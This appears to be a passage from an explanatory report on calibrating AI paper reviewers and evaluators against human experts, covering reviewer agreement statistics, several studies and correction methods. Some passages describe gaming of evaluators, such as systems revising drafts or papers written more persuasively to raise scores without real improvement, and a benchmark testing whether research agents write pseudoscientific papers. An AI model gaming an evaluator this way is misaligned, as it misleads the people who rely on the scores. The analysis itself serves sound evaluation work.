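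The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance. Suppose two committees each accept 24 of the same 100 papers. At roughly the rates in the experiments, they would both accept 12, both reject 64 and disagree about the other 24, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.34. If they chose at random, they would both accept only about 6.

An AI reviewer that matched a conference's decisions as closely as a second committee does would therefore reject half of the papers the conference accepted.

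### Why reviewers' correlations vary

The scores that different reviewers give the same paper correlate at about 0.14 to 0.55. Hatzel and colleagues measured some of these correlations and collected the others from earlier work.

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ICLR, a subsample of reviews (Baumann and colleagues) | 0.14 |
| ICLR, all reviews (Baumann and colleagues) | 0.18 |
| ACL Rolling Review, accepted papers | 0.21 |
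| ACL Rolling Review, all papers | 0.26 |
| ACL Rolling Review, rejected papers | 0.41 |
| NeurIPS 2014, adjusted for how reviewers used the scale | 0.55 |

The highest figure comes from Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who reanalysed the 2014 experiment and adjusted for differences in how reviewers used the scale. If one reviewer gives most papers a 7 and another gives most papers a 5, their raw scores will differ even if they rank the papers in the same order. In its summary of the experiments, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the conclusion that about half of the variation in NeurIPS scores was subjective, and a correlation of 0.55 is consistent with that.

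Agreement between reviewers also depends on the mix of papers. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that accepted papers all meet a minimum standard, so reviewers have smaller differences in quality to detect. Cortes and Lawrence likewise found that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. But the figure of 0.41 for rejected papers is uncertain, because only 26 of them had more than one review.

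Averaging scores can also raise a correlation without any reviewer becoming a better judge. If two individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.26, the average scores of two separate groups of three reviewers would correlate at about 0.51.

Two careful reviewers can rate the same paper differently because they notice different real faults, so some disagreement between reviewers isn't error. Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the same papers and found that one human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the criticisms that another had raised.

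### The limit on measurable agreement

Disagreement among experts limits how accurate any evaluator can appear to be. Suppose each reviewer's rating combines a consensus (the average rating that a very large number of reviewers would give) with an individual error, and that two reviewers' ratings have a correlation of 0.26. Even an evaluator that predicted the consensus perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.51, the square root of 0.26, with a single reviewer's ratings, because it could not predict that reviewer's individual errors. Its correlation with the average of three reviewers' ratings would be 0.72.

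A study with one expert per paper can therefore make an excellent evaluator look mediocre. Researchers can correct for this if they know how closely the experts agree with each other.

A model can also agree with experts as well as they agree with each other and still make different mistakes. If a model's ratings and a human reviewer's ratings each correlate at 0.26 with those of another reviewer, both correlate at 0.51 with the consensus. If a conference averages the ratings of four people, their individual errors partly cancel out and the correlation with the consensus rises to 0.76. But if it averages four runs of the model, and the model overrates the same confidently written abstracts each time, the correlation stays at 0.51. Authors can also learn what a particular model overrates, whereas they seldom know who their human reviewers will be.

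The AI Scientist's reviewer is a real example, since it matched human reviewers' balanced accuracy but was much more lenient.

Using several different models may not prevent shared errors, because models that make the same criticisms will probably also miss the same problems. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. About 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% of pairs from two people. Human reviews contained about twice as many criticisms, which lowers their percentage, but not by enough to explain the difference.

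### Ratings of conference papers

Hatzel and colleagues collected model ratings for 984 submissions. Qwen3.6-35B's ratings correlated best with human ratings, at 0.281 averaged over five prompts, slightly higher than the 0.264 between human reviewers. But the lowest average error from any model, even with a favourable choice of prompt, was 0.65 points, barely below the 0.68 from giving every paper a 2.5.

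The correlation overstates how closely the models match human reviewers, because when a paper had several human reviews, Hatzel and colleagues compared the model's score with the closest one. Even random scores would show some positive correlation under this rule, because it pairs a high random score with the higher human score and a low one with the lower. Rejected papers are a better test, since few of them had a second review. On those papers, GPT-5.4 had the highest correlation averaged over prompts, at 0.194, compared with 0.408 between human reviewers, though the human figure is uncertain.

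The errors were large partly because the prompt affected how high a model's scores were overall, which correlation does not measure. On accepted papers, GPT-5.4-mini had an average error of 0.58 points with its best prompt but 0.88 across all five prompts. No prompt was best for every model, so a conference could not rely on a prompt that had worked well with a different model.

Hatzel and colleagues report an error of 0.25 for the human reviewers, far lower than any model's. This figure is doubtful because it includes an error of only 0.04 for rejected papers, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.408.

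Ratings of individual papers were unstable even when the model and prompt stayed the same. Hatzel and colleagues ran the four open-weight models three times with each prompt. Average results over the whole set hardly changed, but the three scores were not all the same for 40.5% of papers, and they were more than half a point apart for 22.1%.

Stability isn't a sign of accuracy, though. Llama-3.3-70B was the most stable of the four models and had the largest average error, 1.10 points. Qwen3.6-35B was the least stable and had the highest correlation with human ratings.

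### Ratings of research ideas

The survey by Bao and colleagues has far more expert ratings, but of research ideas rather than finished papers. Language models proposed hypotheses from the research questions of thousands of preprints, and the preprints' authors rated them. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, covering each hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt it.

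Three models from 2025 then rated the hypotheses using the same instructions. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any criterion. The best model was OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which could search the literature. The models' ratings clustered just above the middle of the nine-point scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

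A correlation of 0.35 is hard to interpret without knowing how well two scientists would agree about the same hypothesis. Bao and colleagues instead used 26,731 conference submissions as a reference, and found that reviewers agreed about which of two papers was better 61% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, this is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.34, so the best model may have come close to ordinary human agreement.

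The comparison is rough, because rating a hypothesis about one's own research differs from reviewing a conference paper. The two papers in a pair also usually had different reviewers. Two experts who had each read both papers would probably agree more often.

The correlation may also understate how well the models did, because they had no information about how generously each scientist rates. Comparing hypotheses rated by the same scientist removes this problem. Bao and colleagues did this for 5,000 pairs, counting the model as correct if it gave a higher rating to the hypothesis the scientist preferred. The models were correct 30% to 55% of the time, depending on the model and criterion. Many of these results are worse than guessing, presumably because giving both hypotheses the same rating counted as incorrect.

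Accuracy rose to between 53% and 61% when the team asked the models directly which hypothesis was better, though the models' answers could change when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning. A smaller model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better still. Direct comparison also reduced ties in Landesberg's chatbot experiment.

The scientists' ratings were also biased. The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own work, and rated those ideas as more feasible and more likely to be true, so a model that disagreed with a scientist about an unfamiliar idea was not necessarily wrong.

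### Choosing between two reports

In one small experiment, a model agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, used an automated system to carry out research ideas and write reports on the results. They recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and relevant expertise. For each of ten pairs of reports, five of them chose the better report without knowing which method had produced the ideas. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgements, while two experts judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time.

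A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other by siding with the majority. If four of five experts prefer the same report, a model that also prefers it agrees with 80% of them, although only 60% of the pairs of experts agree. If five experts judge each pair of reports and agree with each other 58% of the time, a model that always sides with the majority would agree with 72% to 78% of their individual judgements. GPT-5.5's agreement with the experts was therefore not far from the maximum.

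Ten pairs are too few to establish that GPT-5.5 was better than a typical expert. The 95% confidence interval for its agreement runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. The model chose the majority's preferred report in eight of the ten pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

### Useful reviews and valid scores

A review is useful if it raises true and important points, while a score is valid if better papers tend to get higher scores. An AI reviewer could list eight real weaknesses in every paper and give each paper a 5. Authors would find the reviews useful, but a conference couldn't use the scores to decide which papers to accept.

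To test how useful reviews are, Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 separate criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI reviewers that could also read the papers' code and supplementary files. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. They also identified the best and worst human reviewers for each paper.

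| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated person, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated person was statistically significant. The models made many of their mistakes because they didn't know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread over long files, or exaggerated minor issues.

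Limiting each AI reviewer to five criticisms probably helped the models, although Kim and colleagues consider it a handicap. The models had to choose their most important criticisms, whereas the human reviews contained about nine on average. A person who adds five small corrections to a list of four serious problems has written a more useful review but gets a lower percentage. When the scientists judged whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human reviewer in 48.6% of cases.

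Pairs of scientists independently assessed 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but on how significant it was only 59.9% of the time. Because most criticisms were correct, two scientists would have agreed on correctness about 80% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when most answers are the same and came to 0.82.

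In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) make a stronger claim for the models. They used 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service developed at Harvard that pays experts to review drafts before the authors submit them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their human reviews as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a specially written prompt and web search.

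GPT-5.5 compared the AI and human reviews without knowing which was which, and former editors of major journals judged a sample. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews were preferred by wide margins on every criterion. The AI reviews contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of that in the human reviews.

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) summarises the objections to King and Worthington's study that other researchers raised within days. Almost all the papers were quantitative, although King and Worthington describe the collection as wide-ranging. A language model generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, and nobody checked them against criteria devised by people. The former editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. Erz still believes language models are excellent at reviewing papers.

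The editors' expertise matters because sometimes only a specialist can recognise that a plausible criticism is mistaken. In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists from the relevant subfields found that AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewers. King and Worthington found the opposite for incorrect claims, but they used a newer model, so improvements in the models may also explain the difference.

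King and Worthington cite two other comparisons that disagree. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, the human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without being told which reviews an AI had written. They gave the AI reviews higher marks on five of seven criteria.

None of this establishes that a model's score is valid. Under the rapidPeer instructions, reviewers should help the author revise and not focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. The study also did not measure whether papers improved after revision.

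### Measures of review quality that reward style

Researchers increasingly use language-model measures to judge reviews as well as papers, and these measures can also depend on style. *Judging a Review by its Cover* examines 29 such measures using 674 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS and 4,044 rewrites of them. The rewrites were meant to change the wording but keep every judgement, argument and recommendation. Annotators checked 50 pairs, and in 94% of their answers they judged that both versions would give an author equivalent feedback.

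Scores changed significantly on 23 of the 29 measures. Only seven passed a separate test of whether any change was small enough to ignore, including one whose change was significant but tiny. Most of the stable measures concerned specific content, such as the number of actionable points. Measures of broad qualities such as fairness, constructiveness and depth were usually unstable.

Some scores rose after rewriting and others fell. One overall score rose by 5.6 points out of 100, while another measure's rating for analytical depth fell by 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. The count of 23 may be somewhat too high, because the analysis treated the about six rewrites of each review as independent.

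A comparison that relies on a single model's opinion of two reviews could simply measure which review is better written. King and Worthington guarded against this problem by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style and by asking the former editors for their judgement.

### Agreement on conditions, weaknesses and quality

Agreement also depends on what the expert and the model have to judge, as Lee and colleagues showed when they checked the rubric grader used in *Into the Unknown*. The scientist behind each original paper answered three questions about each of three AI-written follow-ups, without knowing which agents had written them. The team split the answers into separate judgements and compared them with the grader's.

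| Question for the scientist | Number of judgements | Covered by the rubrics | Agreement where covered, averaged over papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal of the follow-up? | 41 | 41 | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 80% |
| Is it near the original paper's standard of quality or impact? | 73 | 55 | 69% |

The grader did best on the conditions the scientists had set in advance, and worst on general quality and impact. The last column leaves out judgements that the rubrics did not cover. If we count those as disagreements, the grader matched 35 of the 73 judgements about quality and impact, or 48%.

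One disagreement shows why quality is harder to judge. A scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The grader gave the paper high marks for engaging with the literature because it compared the method with several earlier ones. The scientist accepted that the paper made these comparisons, but they did not explain why the method took the form it did.

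The perfect agreement in the first row is partly a result of the design. The scientists helped write the conditions, so they and the grader were applying the same standard. The grader also found that every submission failed at least one of the requirements for its topic, and it is easier to agree about papers that clearly fall short. In the last row, only one scientist judged each paper, so the 69% can't be compared with how often experts agreed with each other. Two scientists might not have agreed much more often, given how often scientists disagreed about significance in the study by Kim and colleagues.

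These results help explain why the other studies differ. Hatzel and colleagues compared overall ratings, Bao and colleagues asked for broad judgements such as novelty, and both found weak agreement. Kim and colleagues found that models often identify real problems in a paper, which requires a more specific judgement. A model can therefore be good at criticising individual problems but poor at deciding how much they should lower a paper's score.

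Even with a detailed rubric, a model can give the same submission different overall grades on repeated runs. Lee and colleagues had two models grade the same 52 submissions four times each. GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 57.7%, even though Claude was more consistent on individual rubric items. A submission had to pass every item, so a changed answer on one item could reverse the overall grade only if the submission passed all the others. Claude's changed answers more often affected the items that decided the overall grade.

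Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public. The agent had six days and a budget of $3,000 for model use on each question. The original authors, who knew the questions unusually well after spending months on them, then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission and gave overall ratings of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

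The agent had also obtained AI reviews of its drafts. Over dozens of rounds, its own reviews never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the problems the authors later identified. The authors knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the AI reviews reached the same verdict, so this bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. Agreement about two clearly weak papers is a modest achievement, because human reviewers also seem to agree more about bad papers than about good ones.

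## How to calibrate a model's scores against experts

How closely a model's scores match experts' judgements depends on the model, the prompt, the papers and the question, so a developer can't rely on an agreement figure from someone else's study. To calibrate the scores, the developer has experts label a sample of the papers being scored, measures how the scores differ from those labels, and corrects the scores or limits their use.

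Suppose an AI system has written more than 1,000 papers. An evaluator can score them all in a day, but the developer can pay experts to read only 100 or 200.

### Decide what the scores are for

Whether an evaluator is good enough depends on whether the developer wants to report the papers' average quality, compare the system with another one, or pick a single paper to submit. If the evaluator overrates every paper equally, its comparisons are still right. If its errors are large but cancel out, its average is right but many of its decisions about single papers are wrong.

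The question for the experts has to be specific, because each expert would choose their own standard for answering "Is this a good paper?" A question such as "Would you accept this paper at a main conference, having checked the code?" is closer to a decision someone will make.

Calibration also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Melamed, Zukerman and colleagues (2026), in *TAG*, describe a Microsoft system that writes rules for detecting suspicious activity on computer networks and uses model evaluators to check them. They tuned the evaluators to pass few bad rules, even if that meant rejecting more good ones, because a bad rule goes to every customer, while the system can try again after a rejection. A conference might choose a different balance, since wrongly rejecting a good paper does more harm.

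### Choose the papers to label

The labelled papers should be a random sample of the papers the developer wants to score. An evaluator that does well on old conference papers may do worse on AI-written ones, or on papers by authors who know about the evaluator. If a system revises its drafts to raise their scores, the sample has to come from the revised drafts.

A developer who wants to choose among drafts needs labels for several drafts of each paper. In Landesberg's chatbot study, the top-scoring answer tied with at least one other for 99% of prompts, and a sample with one answer per prompt would not have shown these ties.

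A random sample contains few of the highest-scoring papers, and errors on those papers matter most if the developer selects by score. Experts could instead label the 20 top-scoring papers out of 1,000 and a random 80 of the other 980. To estimate the average for the whole set, the developer must then count each of the 80 as 12.25 papers and each of the 20 as one. Without these weights, the top papers would count for a fifth of the average instead of a fiftieth.

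### Get independent labels from several experts

Experts shouldn't see the evaluator's score or review, which could influence their own ratings, and they shouldn't know which system wrote the paper. They should also rate each paper before discussing it with anyone. If they have to judge whether the experiments were run as described, they need the code and logs.

With a fixed number of ratings, the developer has to choose between more papers and more experts per paper. Suppose experts' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, and two experts' ratings of the same paper have a correlation of 0.26, as on ACL Rolling Review. One rating for each of 300 papers gives an average with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.087 points. Three ratings for each of 100 papers give an average with a standard error of 0.107 points.

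Spreading the ratings over more papers therefore gives a better estimate of the average. But one rating per paper can't show how far experts agree. A reasonable compromise is to collect one expert rating for most papers and three for the rest.

### Keep a test set apart

Developers often rewrite an evaluator's prompt after seeing where it disagrees with experts. Its agreement with experts on those papers then overstates how well it would agree with them on new ones, as probably happened with Wahi's code evaluator. Melamed and colleagues avoid this by splitting the expert labels into three parts. They use 60% of the labels to have a language model revise the prompt, another 20% to choose which version to keep, and the last 20% to measure how well that version agrees with the expert.

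The test set can be very small. If experts label 200 papers and a fifth are set aside for testing, it contains only 40. An evaluator that agrees with the experts on 32 of those has an observed agreement of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 90%. A developer who never adjusts the prompt can use all 200 papers as the test set.

### Compare the model with the experts

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researchers leave out each person in turn and count how often the model's label is at least as close to the remaining people's labels as the left-out person's label is, and how often the reverse is true. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people.

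"Well enough" includes an allowance for the model's lower cost. When the annotators are experts, the model can score almost 20 percentage points below the expert it is compared with and still win that comparison. A model that passes is therefore an acceptable substitute given its lower cost, but it may not be as good as an expert.

The results varied between tasks and between criteria within a task. When Calderon and colleagues tested models on rating summaries, most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. A model that evaluates papers could likewise pass on clarity but fail on soundness.

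This test needs the same people to label every item, which peer review rarely allows. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws, for example, three human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the model's label, and measures how much agreement across the items changes. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%, so a chance-corrected agreement of 0.40 could fall to 0.34.

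About 100 items were often enough for the test. Across 201 combinations of model and dataset, the models passed the test in 35% with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each combination. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement between people is at least 0.2, a level that overall ratings of conference papers may not reach.

Neither test justifies replacing a whole panel, because both compare the model with one person at a time and models tend to share errors.

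### Two benchmark calibrations

Two benchmarks show how much the design of a calibration matters. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has AI agents answer questions about US law. *PseudoBench* (2026) tests whether AI research agents will write papers supporting pseudoscientific claims, such as the claim that a perpetual motion machine is possible. Both use GPT-5.4 as the evaluator, and both teams compared its judgements with people's.

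| | Legal Research Bench | PseudoBench |
|---|---|---|
| People who labelled | Three attorneys | One annotator |
| Labelled sample | 341 rubric items from 45 answers to 15 questions | 100 reports, scored on 14 criteria |
| Agents in the sample | Models from several companies | Codex only |
| GPT-5.4's agreement with people | 87.4% (kappa 0.715) | Weighted kappa 0.924 |
| People's agreement with each other | 83.4% (kappa 0.644) | Not measured |

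PseudoBench has the higher kappa, 0.924, but the weaker evidence. It used only one annotator, so we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed with that annotator more or less than the evaluator did. Weighted kappa also gives partial credit for near misses. The calculation pools all 14 criteria, so if most reports score high on structure and lower on other criteria, the evaluator can reach much of this agreement without distinguishing good reports from bad ones. The benchmark ranks seven agents, but the check covers only one of them.

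An evaluator can also have both a high kappa and a large bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another candidate evaluator, had a kappa of 0.813 with the same annotator, but its scores for how closely the reports followed the pseudoscientific claim were almost 10 points out of 100 higher than the annotator's.

Legal Research Bench has an expert baseline, but it measures the attorneys' agreement differently from the model's. Pairs of attorneys agreed with each other 83.4% of the time on average, while GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of three attorneys 87.4% of the time. If pairs agreed 83.4% of the time, the attorneys must have split two to one on about a quarter of the items. GPT-5.4's average agreement with individual attorneys could then be anywhere from about 79% to 88%, so it may be lower or higher than the attorneys' agreement with each other.

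Drozdov and colleagues report false positives of 5.6% and false negatives of 7.0% as shares of all items. The attorneys passed 67.7% of the items, so GPT-5.4's sensitivity was about 0.90 and its specificity about 0.83. Misreading 5.6% as the share of items the attorneys failed but GPT-5.4 passed, out of all those the attorneys failed, would give a specificity of 0.94.

An answer in this benchmark counts as correct only if it satisfies every rubric item, and each answer in the sample had seven or eight. If GPT-5.4's errors were independent, it would pass only about 44% of fully correct answers. The team therefore also compared grades for whole answers, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on 86.7% of them. This is reassuring, but the sample was small, with 45 answers to 15 questions.

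### Correct a pass rate

Suppose an evaluator passes 60% of an AI system's papers. On labelled papers, it passes 90% of those that experts consider good (a sensitivity of 0.90) and rejects 70% of those they consider bad (a specificity of 0.70). Its passes include most of the good papers and some of the bad ones:

pass rate = sensitivity × share good + (1 − specificity) × share bad

Solving for the share of good papers gives the correction:

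share good = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, which dates from 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. If the specificity of 0.70 comes from 100 bad papers, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.79, and the corrected pass rate could be from 41% to 57%. If the sensitivity comes from 100 good papers and the pass rate from 1,000 other papers, including all three sources of error widens that range to about 40% to 60%.

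*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for this estimate and a way to narrow it by choosing how to divide the labels between good and bad papers. If only 5% of the papers are good, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so most of the labels should go to bad papers.

If the 200 labelled papers were a random sample from the batch, the developer would get a more precise estimate of the batch's share of good papers by ignoring the evaluator and using the expert labels alone. That estimate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the corrected pass rate. The correction is useful when the labelled papers come from elsewhere, or when someone chose them to include enough bad ones, because the share of good papers among them then can't be used to estimate the batch's share.

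Kim and colleagues used this correction in their study of peer reviews, where a model judged whether pairs of criticisms made the same point. They checked the model on 164 labelled pairs and found a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. With three false matches in 94 pairs, the true false-match rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. This uncertainty matters because two human reviewers make the same point in only about 3% of pairs. The team therefore included uncertainty about both error rates in its confidence intervals.

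A weak evaluator makes the correction unstable. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer's sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 48% give a denominator (sensitivity + specificity − 1) of only 0.24, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes an error of more than four points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting this denominator and treating estimates more cautiously when it is small.

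Gaming can make the correction wrong, because the formula assumes the error rates stay the same. Suppose authors learn to make bad papers more convincing, and the specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.50. Half the papers are still good, but the evaluator now passes 0.90 × 50% + 0.50 × 50% = 70%. The old correction gives (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 67%. The developer would report that the share of good papers had risen from 50% to 67% when it hadn't changed. The developer can't detect the mistake from the scores alone, because a real improvement to 67% would produce the same pass rate.

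*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a method that can use different error rates for different groups of outputs. This could help if, for example, an evaluator is more lenient towards theoretical papers than experimental ones. But a developer who doesn't know which papers have been gamed can't put them in a separate group.

### Correct an average score

Suppose the evaluator gives 1,000 papers an average score of 6.8. Experts rate 100 other papers from the same set, and their ratings average 1.5 points lower than the evaluator's scores for those papers. Subtracting 1.5 from 6.8 gives an estimated expert average of 5.3 for the whole set.

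This is the simplest case of a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for combining a few measurements with many predictions. The method makes no assumptions about the model that produces the predictions, but the 100 papers must be a random sample from the same set, so that the evaluator's average error is the same for both groups.

The precision of the estimate depends on how closely the scores follow the experts' ratings. Suppose the experts' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the evaluator's scores one of 0.9. If the correlation between them is 0.6, the variance of the difference between a rating and a score is

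1.5² + 0.9² − 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.44

The squared standard error is the sum of 1.44/100 for the average difference and 0.9²/1,000 for the average score, which gives a standard error of 0.123. The experts' ratings of the 100 papers alone would have a standard error of 1.5/√100 = 0.150, so using the evaluator makes the estimate more precise.

If the correlation is 0.15, the variance of the difference is 2.655 and the standard error is 0.165, so using the evaluator makes the estimate worse. With these standard deviations, the full correction helps only if the correlation is above about 0.33. Many correlations between model and human ratings of papers and research ideas are lower than that.

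*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by weighting the evaluator's scores. Suppose the 100 labelled papers average 5.4 from the experts and 6.9 from the evaluator. The evaluator gives the other 1,000 papers an average of 6.8, which suggests that the labelled papers are slightly better than typical. The full correction subtracts the entire difference of 0.1 from the experts' average, giving an estimate of 5.3. With a weight of 0.23, the estimate falls only to 5.38. With a weight of zero, the developer ignores the evaluator and reports 5.4.

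The best weight is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations (1.5/0.9), divided by 1 plus the ratio of labelled to unlabelled papers (1.1).

| Correlation | Standard error, full correction | Best weight | Standard error, best weight | Standard error, experts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.123 | 0.91 | 0.123 | 0.150 |
| 0.15 | 0.165 | 0.23 | 0.148 | 0.150 |

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the evaluator is biased, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as expert labels alone. The method also works for pass rates. In the earlier example, with 200 randomly chosen labelled papers, it would reduce the standard error from 3.5 percentage points, using the experts' labels alone, to 2.9.

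### How many expert labels a model can save

Scoring more papers with the model helps only up to a point. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that even an unlimited supply of model scores multiplies the value of the expert labels by at most

1 / (1 − correlation²)

If a model's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with expert scores, combining them with 100 expert labels gives at most as much information as 156 expert labels alone. At 0.28, about the highest correlation that Hatzel and colleagues found for conference papers, the equivalent is at most 109 labels.

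To estimate the average to within 0.3 points with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 96 expert labels. That falls to about 61 if the developer also has an evaluator whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the experts' and can run it on an unlimited number of other papers. For a margin of 0.1 points, the numbers are about 860 and 550. A good evaluator therefore reduces the expert labelling by about a third, but most of it is still necessary.

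Dorner and colleagues also prove that no unbiased method of this kind can more than double the value of the labels when the evaluator is no more accurate at judging answers than the evaluated model is at giving them. In their experiments with question answering and chatbots, the possible gain was usually below that limit. The main exception was when the strongest models judged a much weaker one.

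By symmetry, the limit also applies to batches of mostly bad papers. If 95% of the papers deserve rejection, an evaluator that agrees with experts on 94% of them can at best double the value of the labels, because an evaluator that rejected every paper would agree with the experts on 95%.

The limit may not apply where judging is much easier than doing the work. Comparing a paper's numbers with its log files takes far less skill than running the experiments, so an evaluator could be much more accurate at this than an agent is at writing honest papers.

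### Compare systems and judge single papers

An evaluator's error rates can differ between systems, even if they were measured well on one of them. Suppose half of the papers from each of two systems are good, but the evaluator's specificity is 0.70 for the first system and 0.50 for the second because the second writes more persuasively. The raw pass rates are 60% and 70%. If the developer corrects both with the first system's error rates, they become 50% and 67%, which widens the false gap from 10 points to 17.

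Fiedler found a real case of this with answers to biology questions. One evaluator's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using one calibration for both models could then make the better one look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. The safest approach is to have experts label papers from each system.

A model's scores need calibrating even when it agrees closely with experts. Suppose 60 of 100 papers are good and an evaluator agrees with experts on 85. Its pass rate is 75% if all 15 errors are bad papers that it passes, and 45% if they are all good papers that it rejects. When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to mark a test, simulated improved versions of another model were ranked in exactly the reverse order. GPT-4 had 84% of the answers right, but better models lost marks for correctly answering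 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong.

A developer might adjust scores for a feature such as length to make comparisons fairer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that adjusting for length helped on a dataset where length was unrelated to quality. On a set of summaries where people rated longer ones higher, it made the evaluator worse at finding the best summaries. The developer should therefore use expert labels to find out what length predicts, instead of assuming that it is irrelevant.

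Decisions about single papers are the most demanding use of a model's scores. Subtracting 1.5 from every score corrects the average but doesn't change the ranking. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, a paper with a score of 6.8 has an expected expert rating of 5.3. The standard error of the set's average was 0.12, but one expert's rating of this paper could easily be anywhere from about 3 to 7.7. If the correlation were 0.15, even a paper with a score of 8.6, two standard deviations above the average, would have an expected expert rating of only about 5.8.

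### Set an expiry condition

A calibration should come with a statement of when to stop using it. Some reasons to stop are easy to specify in advance, such as a new version of the evaluator, a changed prompt or a new version of the system that writes the papers. Others are harder to notice, especially when authors gradually learn what the evaluator scores highly. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, raise the related question of how long a model trained as an evaluator remains useful.

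Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose auditing the calibration regularly. The developer uses a small labelled sample to learn what reference rating each score predicts. For every new system or period, experts label a few more outputs, and the developer tests whether the experts' ratings differ on average from the predictions. If they do, the developer recalibrates with new labels or stops reporting absolute scores.

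Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 chatbot prompts with five systems, one of them deliberately unhelpful. The calibration from the first system passed the audit for the ordinary systems but failed for the unhelpful one, whose true ratings averaged 0.31 lower than predicted on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the evaluation 50 times, none of the confidence intervals based on uncorrected scores contained the true value. Because GPT-5 supplied the ratings treated as true, the experiment supports the statistical method but doesn't establish that GPT-5 agrees with people.

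A small audit can detect strong gaming but not mild gaming. Suppose the original difference of 1.5 points came from 100 papers, and the correlation was 0.6. If scores rise by 1.21 points with no improvement in quality, as they might after Yang's repeated edits, about 10 newly labelled papers give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The same chance of detecting the 0.45-point rise from Baumann's single rewrite requires about 125 papers, more than the original calibration used.

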